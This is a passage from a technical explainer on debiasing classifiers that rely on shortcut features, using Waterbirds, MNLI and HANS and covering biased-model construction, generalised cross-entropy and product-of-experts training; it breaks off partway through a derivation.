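# Debiasing a classifier with a deliberately biased model

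## Shortcut features and the two-stage idea

Two-stage debiasing is a way of training a classifier on data that contain a misleading cue. A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences, one label from a fixed list. If an incidental property of the inputs, called a shortcut feature, is correlated with the label in the training data, the classifier can score well by predicting from that property, but it will then fail on inputs where the correlation doesn't hold. In two-stage debiasing, engineers train a biased model to predict from the shortcut feature. They use its successes and failures to train a debiased model, which relies on the shortcut less and is the only one of the two they deploy.

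### Birds and backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds, the image dataset that most of this research uses as its example, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. In the test set, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

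A standard image network trained on these pictures reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. It classified every training image correctly, including waterbirds over land, so nobody could have found the problem from training accuracy.

Waterbirds is artificial, but the failure also occurs in practice. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers in the images. Both the markers and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals, so the markers correlated with the diagnosis. Test data usually come from the same source as training data and contain the same correlation, so average accuracy tends to look fine until the model is used at a new hospital.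 Research on this problem appears under several names, including shortcut learning, spurious correlation and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums).

### Negation and word overlap

The main text example is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. The MNLI (or MultiNLI) dataset has 392,702 training pairs. For each premise they were given, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label.

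Many workers wrote contradictions by negating the premise, which is the quickest way to write one. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, for which the contradicting hypothesis was that she is not taking money for any of her sticks. They then trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone, and it performed well even though the correct label depends on the premise. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that 76% of MNLI hypotheses containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" are labelled contradiction, against 30% of those containing none of these words. The count leaves out "not". Some phrases predict the label even more reliably. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and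 Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every training hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. Models learn to associate negation with contradiction. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, cite models that predict a contradiction between "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats".

A second MNLI shortcut is to predict entailment when all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not ("I don't care" against "I care"), so a model could handle those pairs with an extra rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

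To find out whether models had adopted the rule, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set in which word overlap no longer predicts the label. Test data of this kind, where the shortcut has stopped working, make up a challenge test set. HANS covers three versions of the overlap cue:

- The hypothesis reuses words of the premise in any order. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
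- The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

HANS has ten sentence templates for each version of the rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs generated from each template. It uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences.

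McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was then the state of the art. All four did well on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the overlap rule gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it gave the wrong one. Guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Scores this far below chance are stronger evidence that the models relied on overlap than scores near chance would be, because a model that couldn't process the sentences reliably would give mixed answers, whereas these models gave the answer that the overlap rule predicts almost every time.

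### Why ordinary training picks up the shortcut

For each possible label a classifier computes a number called a logit. To turn the logits z₁, …, z_K into class probabilities, it applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the logits for a sentence pair are 2 for entailment and 0 for each of the other two labels. The class probabilities are then about 79%, 11% and 11%. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is 0.24 if entailment is correct and 2.24 if contradiction is correct.

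Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The gradient measures how fast, and in which direction, the loss changes as each parameter changes, and training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. For cross-entropy, the gradient at the correct label's logit is that label's probability minus one, and the gradient at any other label's logit is that other label's probability. In the example, the gradient at the correct logit has size 0.21 if the answer is entailment and 0.89 if it is contradiction. Examples that the model already predicts correctly and confidently therefore change it very little, and several debiasing methods depend on this.

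Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over the training set, counting every example equally. This causes problems when a shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, the background alone gives the right label for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%), so a network can greatly lower its average loss by learning to tell water from forest. It can then memorise the other 240 images, which would explain how accuracy was perfect on the training set but 60.0% on new images.

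A correlation in the data does not always do this damage. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on coloured images of handwritten digits in which colour and digit almost always went together, then tested them on images where the two were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit got 50.3% right, compared with 96.4% for one trained on data without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour could have used the digit as a shortcut, but its accuracy stayed at practically 100%. Colour is easier to learn than shape, and Nam and colleagues conclude that a network adopts a shortcut only when the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. They also found that the network then learns the shortcut first.

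### What exactly is biased

He and colleagues put the problem in terms of probability distributions. Let x be the input, y the label, P the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution that the model will meet in use, with p and q for the corresponding probabilities. They assume that x has two parts, b(x) and g(x), which are independent of each other once the label is known. The part g(x) relates to the label in the same way in both settings: p(g(x) | y) = q(g(x) | y). The part b(x) does not. Dataset bias is the case where

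p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x)),

meaning that the same value of b(x) goes with different label probabilities in training and in use. The feature itself can be just as common in both.

Waterbirds shows the change in numbers. In the training set a picture with water in it shows a waterbird 85% of the time. In the test set the figure is 22%, and it is also 22% for pictures with land, so the background there gives no information about the bird. (The match with the definition's simplest case is not perfect, since water backgrounds also become more common, rising from 26% of the training images to half of the test images.)

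Under this definition, the problem is the relation between the feature and the label, and the feature itself may be harmless or even indispensable. Without "not", for example, the sentence about the bamboo sticks would mean that the woman is taking money. He et al. therefore reject removing biased features from the training texts and instead try to correct what the model infers from those features.

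As they acknowledge, this definition means that the training data can't show which part of the input is b(x), because nobody training a model has examples from Q. Water and webbed feet both predict waterbirds in the training data, so identifying the background as the part that will stop working requires outside knowledge or an assumption in its place. He et al. supply that knowledge by hand, while Nam et al. assume that the shortcut is whatever is easiest for the network to learn.

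### Groups and the worst group

A training example is bias-aligned if the shortcut classifies it correctly, as with a waterbird over water, and bias-conflicting if the shortcut classifies it wrongly, as with a waterbird over land. The division is less clear for MNLI, where a negation word suggests contradiction but its absence doesn't suggest any particular label.

Examples can be divided more finely into groups, each containing all examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut feature. Group labels are annotations that record which group each example belongs to. Waterbirds has four groups. The table gives the number of training images in each group and the test accuracy that *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports for it after ordinary training.

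| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | 1,057 images, bias-aligned; accuracy 96.3% | 56 images, bias-conflicting; accuracy 72.6% |
| **Landbird** | 184 images, bias-conflicting; accuracy 73.3% | 3,498 images, bias-aligned; accuracy 99.3% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies, here 72.6%. Liu and colleagues report an average of 97.3% for the same model. The average is that high because Waterbirds averages customarily weight each group by its share of the training set, where the two bias-conflicting groups make up 5%. Counting every test image equally would give about 86%.

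Worst-group accuracy also varies between papers. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0%, Liu and colleagues 72.6%, and Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, 74.9%, all with the same type of network. The training settings differed, and they matter a good deal because there are only 56 waterbirds over land to learn from. A debiasing method's gain is most meaningful when it is measured against a baseline from the same paper.

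When Roder and Schweighofer removed those 56 images and the 184 images of landbirds over water from the training set, worst-group accuracy after ordinary training fell from 74.9% to 33.4%.

Models that never trained on Waterbirds also have trouble with it. Roder and Schweighofer measured a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% for CLIP, which matches images to captions, and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a more recent vision-language model, even with an instruction to ignore the background. Shortcuts may not explain all of these errors. *SpurLens* (2025) found similar gaps in other multimodal models, but cautions that the images are cut-and-paste composites, which a model may misclassify because they look odd.

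### Training two models

If a model relies entirely on the shortcut, the examples it gets right are probably bias-aligned and the ones it gets wrong are probably bias-conflicting. Two-stage debiasing builds such a model on purpose, for instance by showing it only part of the input or by stopping its training early. The debiased model then trains on the full input, either by combining its predictions with the biased model's (a product of experts) or by giving extra weight to the examples the biased model got wrong. He, Zha and Wang published a version for natural language inference in 2019, at the same time as Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, who also applied the idea to reading comprehension and to questions about images. Both versions needed a person to identify the shortcut in advance. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues in 2019, and Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych in 2020, also used a first model's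 performance to guide the training of a second. The stated aim of the 2020 paper was to handle biases that nobody has identified. Nam and colleagues applied the approach to images in 2020 and trained both models at the same time. *Just Train Twice*, published by Liu and colleagues in 2021, is a deliberately simpler variant.

There are three main alternatives, each with different requirements. Reweighting by known groups means giving rare groups more weight, or discarding examples from common ones until the groups are the same size. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that this simple balancing matched the more elaborate methods of the time. But it requires group labels, which can take a lot of work to produce. For example, to label online comments by the demographic groups they mention, someone has to check every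 comment for every group.

Term swapping, or counterfactual data augmentation, adds copies of the training texts in which words such as "he" and "she" are swapped, so that neither word predicts the label any longer. The rule for producing these copies is easy to write for pronouns but much harder to write for a feature like word overlap, which is a relation between two sentences and has no opposite to swap in.

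In gradient reversal, a small additional predictor is trained to recover the shortcut feature from the model's internal representation of the input. Training reverses the predictor's gradient before it reaches the rest of the network, which pushes the network to stop encoding the feature. This requires the value of the shortcut feature for each training example. He and colleagues also question removing features from representations of text, because the same word often carries both the misleading cue and the meaning.

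## How the biased model is made

Two-stage debiasing depends on how well the biased model separates bias-aligned training examples from bias-conflicting ones. Ideally, it classifies every bias-aligned example correctly and every bias-conflicting example wrongly. Engineers who know the shortcut can get close to this by controlling what information the model receives. Otherwise, they have to assume something about what networks learn most readily, and the biased model then often learns more than the shortcut.

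### Restricting the input

He et al. generalize the hypothesis-only test of Gururangan et al. They train a model on input that is insufficient for the task and treat its successes as a sign of dataset bias. They build three such models for natural language inference.

- The hypothesis-only model is BERT trained without the premise.
- The bag-of-words model represents each word as a list of numbers and adds up the lists for each sentence. It classifies the pair from the two sums, which contain no information about word order.
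- The handcrafted model uses features chosen to match known shortcuts. They include which hypothesis words also occur in the premise, how large the overlap is, whether the hypothesis contains "not" or "n't", and how much the two sentences differ in length.

They trained these models on MNLI and on SNLI, a similar dataset of 549,367 training pairs based on image captions. The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on.

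| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest label | 34.2% | 35.4% |
| Hypothesis only | 61.8% | 52.5% |
| Bag of words | 81.2% | 66.1% |
| Handcrafted features | 76.7% | 65.4% |
| BERT with the full input | 90.8% | 84.5% |

The hypothesis-only result is the easiest to interpret. The labels are about equally common, so a model without the premise should do little better than guessing. The 28 percentage points it gains over guessing on SNLI must come mostly from how workers worded their hypotheses.

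The bag-of-words result is less clear. This model cannot distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor", so its input is insufficient. But the words alone narrow down what a sentence can mean. If one caption contains "man", "asleep" and "bench" and the other contains "man", "running" and "race", the two probably contradict each other, and a model that predicts contradiction from these words isn't using a shortcut. He et al. therefore don't attribute the model's whole success to bias.

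The debiased model learns to avoid whatever the biased model already predicts well. Debiasing BERT with a biased bag-of-words model lowered its accuracy on SNLI's own test set from 90.8% to 84.7%. The accuracy of a weaker network, which also ignores word order and so has little other information to use, fell from 85.3% to 62.6%.

A challenge test set can show which shortcut a biased model has captured. On the HANS pairs that reuse the premise's words in any order, the handcrafted model had an F1 score of 0 for non-entailment, meaning it didn't recognise any of the non-entailed pairs. (F1 combines the share of these pairs that a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.) The bag-of-words model scored 16.0. The hypothesis-only model scored 44.4, which makes sense because it never sees the premise and so can't measure word overlap.

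Restricting the input requires someone to know roughly where the shortcut is, but not exactly what it is. A hypothesis-only model will pick up any cue in the hypothesis, including ones nobody has noticed. The same approach works for questions about images, where the biased model sees the question but not the image. In *Training Models to Ignore Dataset Bias*, Clark (2020) gives the example of "What color is the grass?", which such a model can answer "green" because that is nearly always right in the training data.

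### Corrupting the input

In a photograph, the shortcut and the object are harder to separate. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) propose damaging the part of the input that carries the real meaning and training the biased model on what remains. They cut a picture into patches and shuffle them, which destroys the shape of a bird but leaves the look of water or forest largely intact. They also filter images by frequency or pixel intensity, or mask the region that contains the object. For text, they shuffle short runs of words. The hypothesis-only model is another example of this approach, since deleting the premise corrupts the sentence pair.

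A corruption can remove too much or too little. Replacing every pixel with random noise destroys the background along with the bird. Painting over the bird would be ideal, but someone would have to outline it in every picture, and for sentence pairs it isn't clear what to outline.

Puli et al. give two conditions for a perfect corruption T(x) of an input x. Let z be the value of the shortcut feature and x* the features that define the label y. T(x) must contain no information about x* beyond what z gives, and it must keep everything in z that helps predict y. A model trained on T(x) then makes the same predictions as one trained on the shortcut itself.

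They also work out how much damage an imperfect corruption can do. Some debiasing methods divide each training example's weight by the probability that the biased model gives to its label, so that shortcut and label become unrelated in the reweighted data. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the probabilities predicted from T(x) and those predicted from z. Let m be an upper limit on the root-mean-square of 1/p(y | T(x)). Both averages are over data in which shortcut and label are unrelated. The reweighted training distribution then lies within a distance of

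m × ε

of the correct one, on a scale where 0 means identical and 2 means no overlap at all.

Suppose there are two equally common labels and the shortcut is right 95% of the time. For bias-conflicting examples, 1/p is about 20, and m is about 14. A typical error of 0.05 in the biased model's probabilities then allows a distance of up to 0.7. This is a worst case, but it suggests that the stronger the shortcut, the more precisely the biased model has to capture it.

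In the experiments, debiasing methods that used models trained on corrupted inputs outperformed ordinary training on Waterbirds, natural language inference and detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Several did about as well as they did with annotations of the shortcut.

A person still has to know enough about the task to choose the corruption. Puli et al. prove that some such extra knowledge is unavoidable. For any learning algorithm that has only labelled training data, there is a classification problem on which it does no better than chance in at least one setting, even though a model that ignored the shortcut would be 90% accurate in every setting. The proof constructs two problems with identical training data, which could be illustrated by two versions of Waterbirds, one where the bird determines the label and one where the background does. Any model that beats chance in every setting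 of one problem falls below chance in some setting of the other, and there is no way to tell from the training data which problem is the real one.

This theorem also applies to methods for unknown shortcuts. Most of these methods assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the task.

### Harmful and harmless shortcuts

The main evidence for this assumption comes from Nam and colleagues, whose experiments with coloured digits showed that a correlation can ruin a model's accuracy on one task but not on the reverse task. They found the same asymmetry in photographs of objects where each kind of object usually came with one kind of image damage, such as fog or pixelation. In both datasets, 99% of the training images followed the correlation. The table gives accuracy on test images in which the two features are unrelated.

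| Task | Correlated feature | Trained with the correlation | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Name the colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Name the object | Type of damage | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Name the type of damage | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

"Learning from Failure" calls a correlation malignant if it lowers accuracy in this way and benign if it doesn't. Its explanation is that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the task. This risks being circular, because most of the evidence that colour is easier is that networks prefer it.

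An additional experiment offers some independent support for the idea that models rely more on a shortcut when it is more conspicuous. As the image damage increased in four steps, accuracy at naming objects fell from 35.4% to 22.7%. However, severe damage also makes the objects harder to see. Making the colour cleaner in the digit images, which does not obscure the digits, left accuracy at around 50%.

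The training curves are more useful for building a biased model. When the correlation was malignant, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose before it began to fall. When the correlation was benign, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. Nam et al. compare this with earlier findings on mislabelled data, where networks fit the common patterns before they memorise the random labels.

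### Generalised cross-entropy

Because the shortcut comes first, a network trained in the normal way is at its most biased early on. Nam et al. try to keep it in that state by changing the loss. With p for the probability of the correct label, they replace the usual −log p with generalised cross-entropy,

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q,

where q is a number above 0 and at most 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is simply 1 − p.

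To see what the change does, differentiate both losses with respect to a model parameter θ:

dCE/dθ = −(1/p) × dp/dθ

dGCE/dθ = −p^(q−1) × dp/dθ

The gradient of generalized cross-entropy is p^q times that of ordinary cross-entropy, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. The factor is close to 1 when p is near 1 and close to 0 when p is near 0. The table shows the effect for q = 0.7, the value Nam et al. used. It lists gradient sizes for the correct label's logit, where ordinary cross-entropy gives 1 − p.

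| Probability of the correct label | Ordinary gradient | Factor p^0.7 | Generalised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Under ordinary cross-entropy, an example with p = 0.1 has nine times the influence of one with p = 0.9. Under the generalised loss, it has about twice the influence, and an example with p = 0.01 has less influence than one with p = 0.9. Once the network has begun to rely on colour, the few digits in unusual colours can do little to correct it. Nam et al. took the loss from research on mislabelled data, where it is meant to stop a network from learning wrong labels. Here, it limits what the biased model learns from digits in unusual colours in the same way.

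They tested how much this matters by training the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy instead and leaving the rest of their method unchanged. On the coloured digits, the debiased model's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than the 50.3% from ordinary training without debiasing. On the damaged photographs, it fell from 41.4% to 25.2%, compared with 22.7% for ordinary training.

The reason seems to be that the ordinary model had learned part of the real task. It classified about half of the bias-conflicting digits correctly, whereas the model trained with generalised cross-entropy was close to random guessing on them. The weighting method in Nam et al. makes this problem worse, because it compares the biased model's loss on each example with the debiased model's. If both models learn in the same way, their losses are about equal on every example and the weights have almost no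 effect.

### When the biased model memorises the exceptions

A biased model can also get bias-conflicting training examples right by memorising them. Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, looked for this in two image datasets, each with two shortcuts. In one, the task was to tell whether a celebrity is smiling, and both gender and age were correlated with the answer. The other, UrbanCars, consists of composite pictures in which the type of car is correlated with the background and with a nearby object. They trained one network with ordinary cross-entropy and one with the generalised loss for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) and measured each group's error rate after every epoch.

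Both networks gradually fitted the bias-conflicting images. By the end of training on the celebrity photographs, the ordinary network made almost no errors on the bias-conflicting ones. Generalised cross-entropy doesn't prevent this, because the factor p^q makes an example's gradient small but never zero.

The biased model can fail by learning the real task or by memorising the exceptions. A test on new images would distinguish these failures, but they affect the debiased model in the same way. In both cases, the biased model's loss is low on nearly all training examples, so it no longer shows which ones are bias-conflicting.

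A biased model that has learned too little causes the opposite problem, because it misclassifies bias-aligned examples as well. There are so many of these that even a low error rate can do harm. In Waterbirds, a model that misclassifies 5% of the bias-aligned training images wrongly flags about 228 of them as exceptions, almost as many as the 240 real exceptions.

### Stopping early and using less data

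The simplest way to prevent memorisation is to stop training before it happens. *Just Train Twice* stops training the biased model after a set number of epochs and treats the examples it misclassifies as bias-conflicting. This assumes that at some point the network has learned the shortcut and little else. Hu et al. doubt that this point always exists. In their experiments, networks trained for only an epoch or two still made a noticeable number of errors on bias-aligned images.

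Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino (2024), in *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation*, stop training the biased model when it reaches a chosen training accuracy, which carries over between datasets better than a number of epochs does. On photographs with correlated image damage, they measured how well the model's errors matched the true bias-conflicting examples. At 75% training accuracy, the correlation was about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. This is far better than chance but still puts many examples in the wrong group. They also tried a version that uses the model's predictions from all epochs instead of a single point in training. Choosing when to stop is hard without knowing the shortcut, and a later section on tuning covers this problem.

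Training on a small part of the data is another way to prevent memorisation, since a network can't memorise examples it has never seen. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) did this for language in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, using only a few thousand training examples. They assume that large pretrained models learn surface patterns first when they have little data. Known shortcuts tend to be simple surface patterns, so a rapid early rise in accuracy probably comes from them.

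Hu et al.'s results suggest that small samples are enough to learn a shortcut. They trained networks on 10% of their 8,000 training images and tested them on new bias-aligned images. For the celebrity photographs, accuracy was 94.0%, compared with 98.4% after training on all the images. For UrbanCars it was 80.0%, compared with 92.4%, so the networks learned that shortcut less well from the smaller sample.

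*IBADR* (2023) uses the same method and measures how biased an example is by the small-sample model's confidence in the correct label. This measure is rough because the model may also be confident about an example that is easy for legitimate reasons.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) report in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* that two methods for training a debiased model did not converge in some of their experiments when the biased model was trained on a small sample.

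A committee of biased models is less dependent on any one sample. In 2022, Kim, Hwang and colleagues proposed training a set of classifiers on different random samples of the data and weighting each example according to how many classifiers got it wrong. A classifier can't have memorised an example that its sample left out, and accidental errors by individual classifiers have less effect on the weights. The method still relies on the assumption that the shortcut is what the classifiers have in common.

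### Small networks and deep networks

A network can also be too small to learn the real task. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues used TinyBERT, a two-layer language model with 4 million parameters, to debias a 110-million-parameter version of BERT. They trained TinyBERT on all of MNLI, where it reached 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for BERT.

To find out what the network had learned, they sorted 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and almost all of those had a negation in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment for 51%, and in most of those the two sentences shared at least five words. They hadn't designed the network to use either shortcut. They also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" seemed to make it predict contradiction, a shortcut they weren't looking for.

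The HANS results are stronger evidence. TinyBERT got 99.8% of examples right when the overlap rule gave the correct answer and 0.4% when it didn't. This is close to ideal behaviour for a biased model, at least for that shortcut.

Biased models made with the small network and the small training sample worked about equally well for debiasing. On the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails, accuracy was 26.7% without debiasing. It rose to 56.4% when researchers combined BERT with TinyBERT in a product of experts, and to 55.2% when they instead used a model trained on 2,000 examples.

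Clark trains a small model and a large one together, in what he calls a mixed-capacity ensemble. The small model captures the simple correlations, leaving the large one to learn the rest. Only the large model is used afterwards. In an experiment with animal photographs, he examined images that most single-patch classifiers got wrong. The errors suggested that these classifiers relied on shortcuts, associating twigs and leaves with insects, open sky with birds, and black-and-white pictures with dogs. They made the last association because the training data contained many black-and-white photographs of dogs.

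*DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) trained a deep and a shallow image network side by side, adding their internal features together before a shared final classifier. The deep network came to rely on the shortcut, while the shallow one learned the real task. For depth, this is the reverse of what the work above suggests, which is that less capable networks are more biased.

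Their explanation uses the rank of a feature, which is roughly the number of independent dimensions needed to represent it. They argue that a shortcut such as colour has a lower rank than the shape of a digit. According to their analysis, the probability that a feature of rank r survives to layer d of a network is roughly proportional to r^(−d). If colour had rank 2 and shape had rank 4, colour would be about 8 times as likely as shape to survive to the third layer and 32 times as likely to survive to the fifth.

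Measurements on untrained networks with three, four and five layers fit this account. Both the digit and the colour became harder to recover from the internal representation as depth increased, and this happened faster for the digit.

The two findings are probably compatible. TinyBERT was trained alone on a task that was too hard for it, so surface cues were most of what it could learn. The shallow network in *DeNetDM* was trained alongside a second network that already relied on the shortcut, and recognising digits is easy enough for a network with one hidden layer. The smaller of two networks is not always the biased one, so the task and the way the two are trained have to be considered.

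After a further stage to train the final debiased model, the method reached 85.2% on the coloured digits, compared with 74.0% for the method of Nam et al. But Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues tuned the deep and shallow networks on a small validation set with shortcut annotations, which methods for unknown shortcuts are supposed to work without.

### Hiding the exceptions during training

Hu and colleagues train the biased model on the full training set but gradually reduce the influence of the exceptions. Every example starts with a weight of 1. After each epoch, they halve the weight of each example that the model gets wrong, so an example misclassified ten times has a weight of about 0.001. Training increasingly concentrates on examples that fit what the model has already learned, which they compare to an echo chamber.

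The method assumes that the examples the model gets wrong early in training are mostly bias-conflicting. This is false for a class the model hasn't learned at all, so the method doesn't lower the weights of a class's examples until the class's error rate falls below a threshold. Waiting matters because a lowered weight never goes back up, even if the model later gets the example right.

The biased model kept a high error rate on bias-conflicting training images throughout. It differed less from an ordinary network on new images. It classified 65.5% of bias-conflicting celebrity photographs correctly, compared with 68.5% for the ordinary network, so it had still learned a good deal about smiling.

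The effect on the debiased model was still large. For smiling, worst-group accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 36.0% for ordinary training and 35.5% for the method of Nam et al., but the average across groups fell from 76.0% to 69.5%. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from 19.2% to 48.5% and the average rose slightly.

### Synthetic images that amplify the shortcut

Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, avoid memorisation by training the biased model only on generated images. They first train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, to generate images for a given class label. If 95% of waterbirds in the training data are over water, the generator will usually draw one over water when given the label "waterbird". The generated training data therefore contains few exceptions, which is useful here but would be a defect for people who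 want varied images.

The generator can also exaggerate what is typical of a class. At each step it makes two predictions of the noise to remove, one that takes the class label into account and one that ignores it. The prediction it uses is

(1 + w) × (prediction with the label) − w × (prediction without it),

so a larger w pushes the picture further towards whatever distinguishes the class in the training data. That includes the shortcut. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after debiasing was 87.9% with w = 0 and 90.8% with w = 1, and higher values brought no further gain.

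For their main experiments, the researchers generated 1,000 images per class and trained the biased model only on these. Two annotators checked the synthetic images for the shortcut, and automatically generated captions for the bird images often included land or water. The researchers then ran the biased model on the real training images and used its output in two ways. The first keeps Nam et al.'s weighting method and replaces only the biased model. The second uses the biased model's errors as substitute group labels for Sagawa et al.'s worst-group training method.

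The table shows results on four test sets. BAR contains pictures of six actions, such as climbing and diving, in places unusual for them. BFFHQ contains faces, with age as the label and gender as the shortcut. The BFFHQ figures are for its bias-conflicting images. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that image networks often misclassify.

| | Waterbirds (worst group) | BAR | BFFHQ | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
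| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 51.9% | 60.1% | 30.3% |
| Method of Nam and colleagues | 78.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% | – |
| Same weighting, biased model from synthetic images | 91.6% | 72.8% | 70.9% | 37.5% |
| Substitute group labels from synthetic images | 90.8% | 70.4% | 74.7% | 39.8% |

Comparing the second and third rows comes closest to isolating the effect of the biased model, and the gain is 8 to 14 percentage points. The comparison isn't fully controlled because at least the BAR figures for the older methods come from earlier work. On Waterbirds, the result matches the 91.4% that Sagawa et al.'s method achieves with real group labels.

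Ciranni and colleagues expect the method to work when the correlation is strong, with at least about 95% of a class following the shortcut, because a generator trained on more varied data would also produce the exceptions. The method did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, a photograph dataset with no known shortcut (84.2% with the method, 83.3% without it). Training the generator on the 19,200 face images took about 14 hours on one data-centre graphics processor, even at 64 by 64 pixels. Ciranni and colleagues also warn that image quality may suffer when the training set is very small.

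## Compensating by combining the two models' predictions

One way to use a biased model is to combine its predictions with those of a second model during training. The second model then only has to learn what the biased model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

### Residual fitting

He et al. named their version DRiFt, for "debias by residual fitting". A residual is the part of the data that an existing model fails to predict. The procedure has four steps.

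1. Train the biased model on restricted input, such as the hypothesis without the premise.
2. Freeze its parameters so that later training can't change them.
3. For each training example, add the biased model's logits to the second model's logits, apply softmax to the sums and compute the cross-entropy loss. Adjust only the second model to reduce this loss.
4. Discard the biased model and use the second model alone.

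Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, because e^(s+t) = e^s × e^t. If the biased model gives label k the probability b_k and the second model gives it p_k, the combined probability is

c_k = b_k p_k / Σ_j b_j p_j

This is a product of experts. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use the same formula.

Suppose the biased model gives labels 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The second model hasn't learned anything yet and gives each label one third, so the combined probabilities equal the biased model's. The gradient at the correct label's logit has size one minus that label's combined probability, which is 0.1 if label 1 is correct and 0.95 if label 2 is correct. In ordinary training, the size would be 0.67 in both cases. So an example that the shortcut explains has much less influence on the second model than usual, and an example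 that contradicts the shortcut has more.

The difference persists as the second model improves. Suppose label 2 is correct and the second model now gives it a probability of 0.9, with 0.05 for each of the others. In ordinary training, the gradient would be 0.1. In the product, label 2 has a probability of only 0.49, so the gradient is 0.51 and training continues to push the second model towards label 2.

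He et al. show that if the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 1, the gradient is zero and the second model learns nothing from the example. They also show that if the biased model gives every label the same probability, the product equals the second model's own prediction and training proceeds as usual. The method therefore needs a biased model that is confidently wrong on some examples, because those examples discourage the second model from using the shortcut.

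Sanh and colleagues found that a biased model can also be too capable. When they replaced TinyBERT with a 41-million-parameter network, the debiased model correctly classified 97% of the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails, but only 3% of those where it works. Its accuracy on MNLI was 28%, lower than it would get by always guessing the most common label. The larger network predicted most of MNLI correctly and confidently, so the strongest remaining gradients came from its mistakes, and the debiased model seems to have learned to do the opposite of the rule.

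### Why the probabilities are multiplied

Clark et al. justify the product with a short derivation. Let s be the shortcut feature, r the rest of the input and y the label. They assume that s and r are independent given y, as He et al. do in their definition of dataset bias. The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label".

p(y | s, r) ∝ p(y | r) × p(s | y, r)  (Bayes' rule)

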